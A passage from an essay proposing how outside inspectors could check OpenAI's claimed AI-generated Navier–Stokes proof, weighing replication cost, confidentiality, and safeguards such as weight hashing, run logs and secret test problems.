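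The objection is much stronger for the Navier–Stokes proof. NPR estimated that the original effort cost $6–10 million, so five repeats could cost $30–50 million. OpenAI also switched to a newer version of the model partway through, so there is no single model to run. OpenAI could still run a useful partial test by repeating the Euler stage, which needed only about 100 agents, for a small fraction of the total cost. This would test whether the agents can solve a hard problem in fluid dynamics unaided, but it would not show how the later steps were found.

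OpenAI could also object that inspectors might help competitors copy its model. But inspectors would not need to take away any weights or raw traces, and the published findings could be mostly numbers. It would be harder to stop someone who had seen how OpenAI organises its agents from describing the method to a rival, so the company could reasonably ask inspectors to sign a confidentiality agreement and to wait before working for a competitor. The agreement would have to leave them free to publish an unfavourable result.

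Security is the best reason to keep the work on company premises. The weights of an unreleased model are very valuable, and a model that can prove new theorems may also be able to find flaws in software. Inspectors could send instructions to OpenAI's staff instead of handling the weights themselves, but the staff could then run a different model or discard failures before the inspectors saw them.

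Some checks would make this harder. The inspectors could watch the staff compute the hash of the weights before and after the tests, and require a numbered log entry for every run when it starts. They could also add a few unpublished problems of their own, with answers encrypted in advance, as the First Proof organisers did. If the model solved the company's famous problem in most runs but failed on every new problem of similar difficulty, the inspectors would have a reason to look for the solution in its training data.
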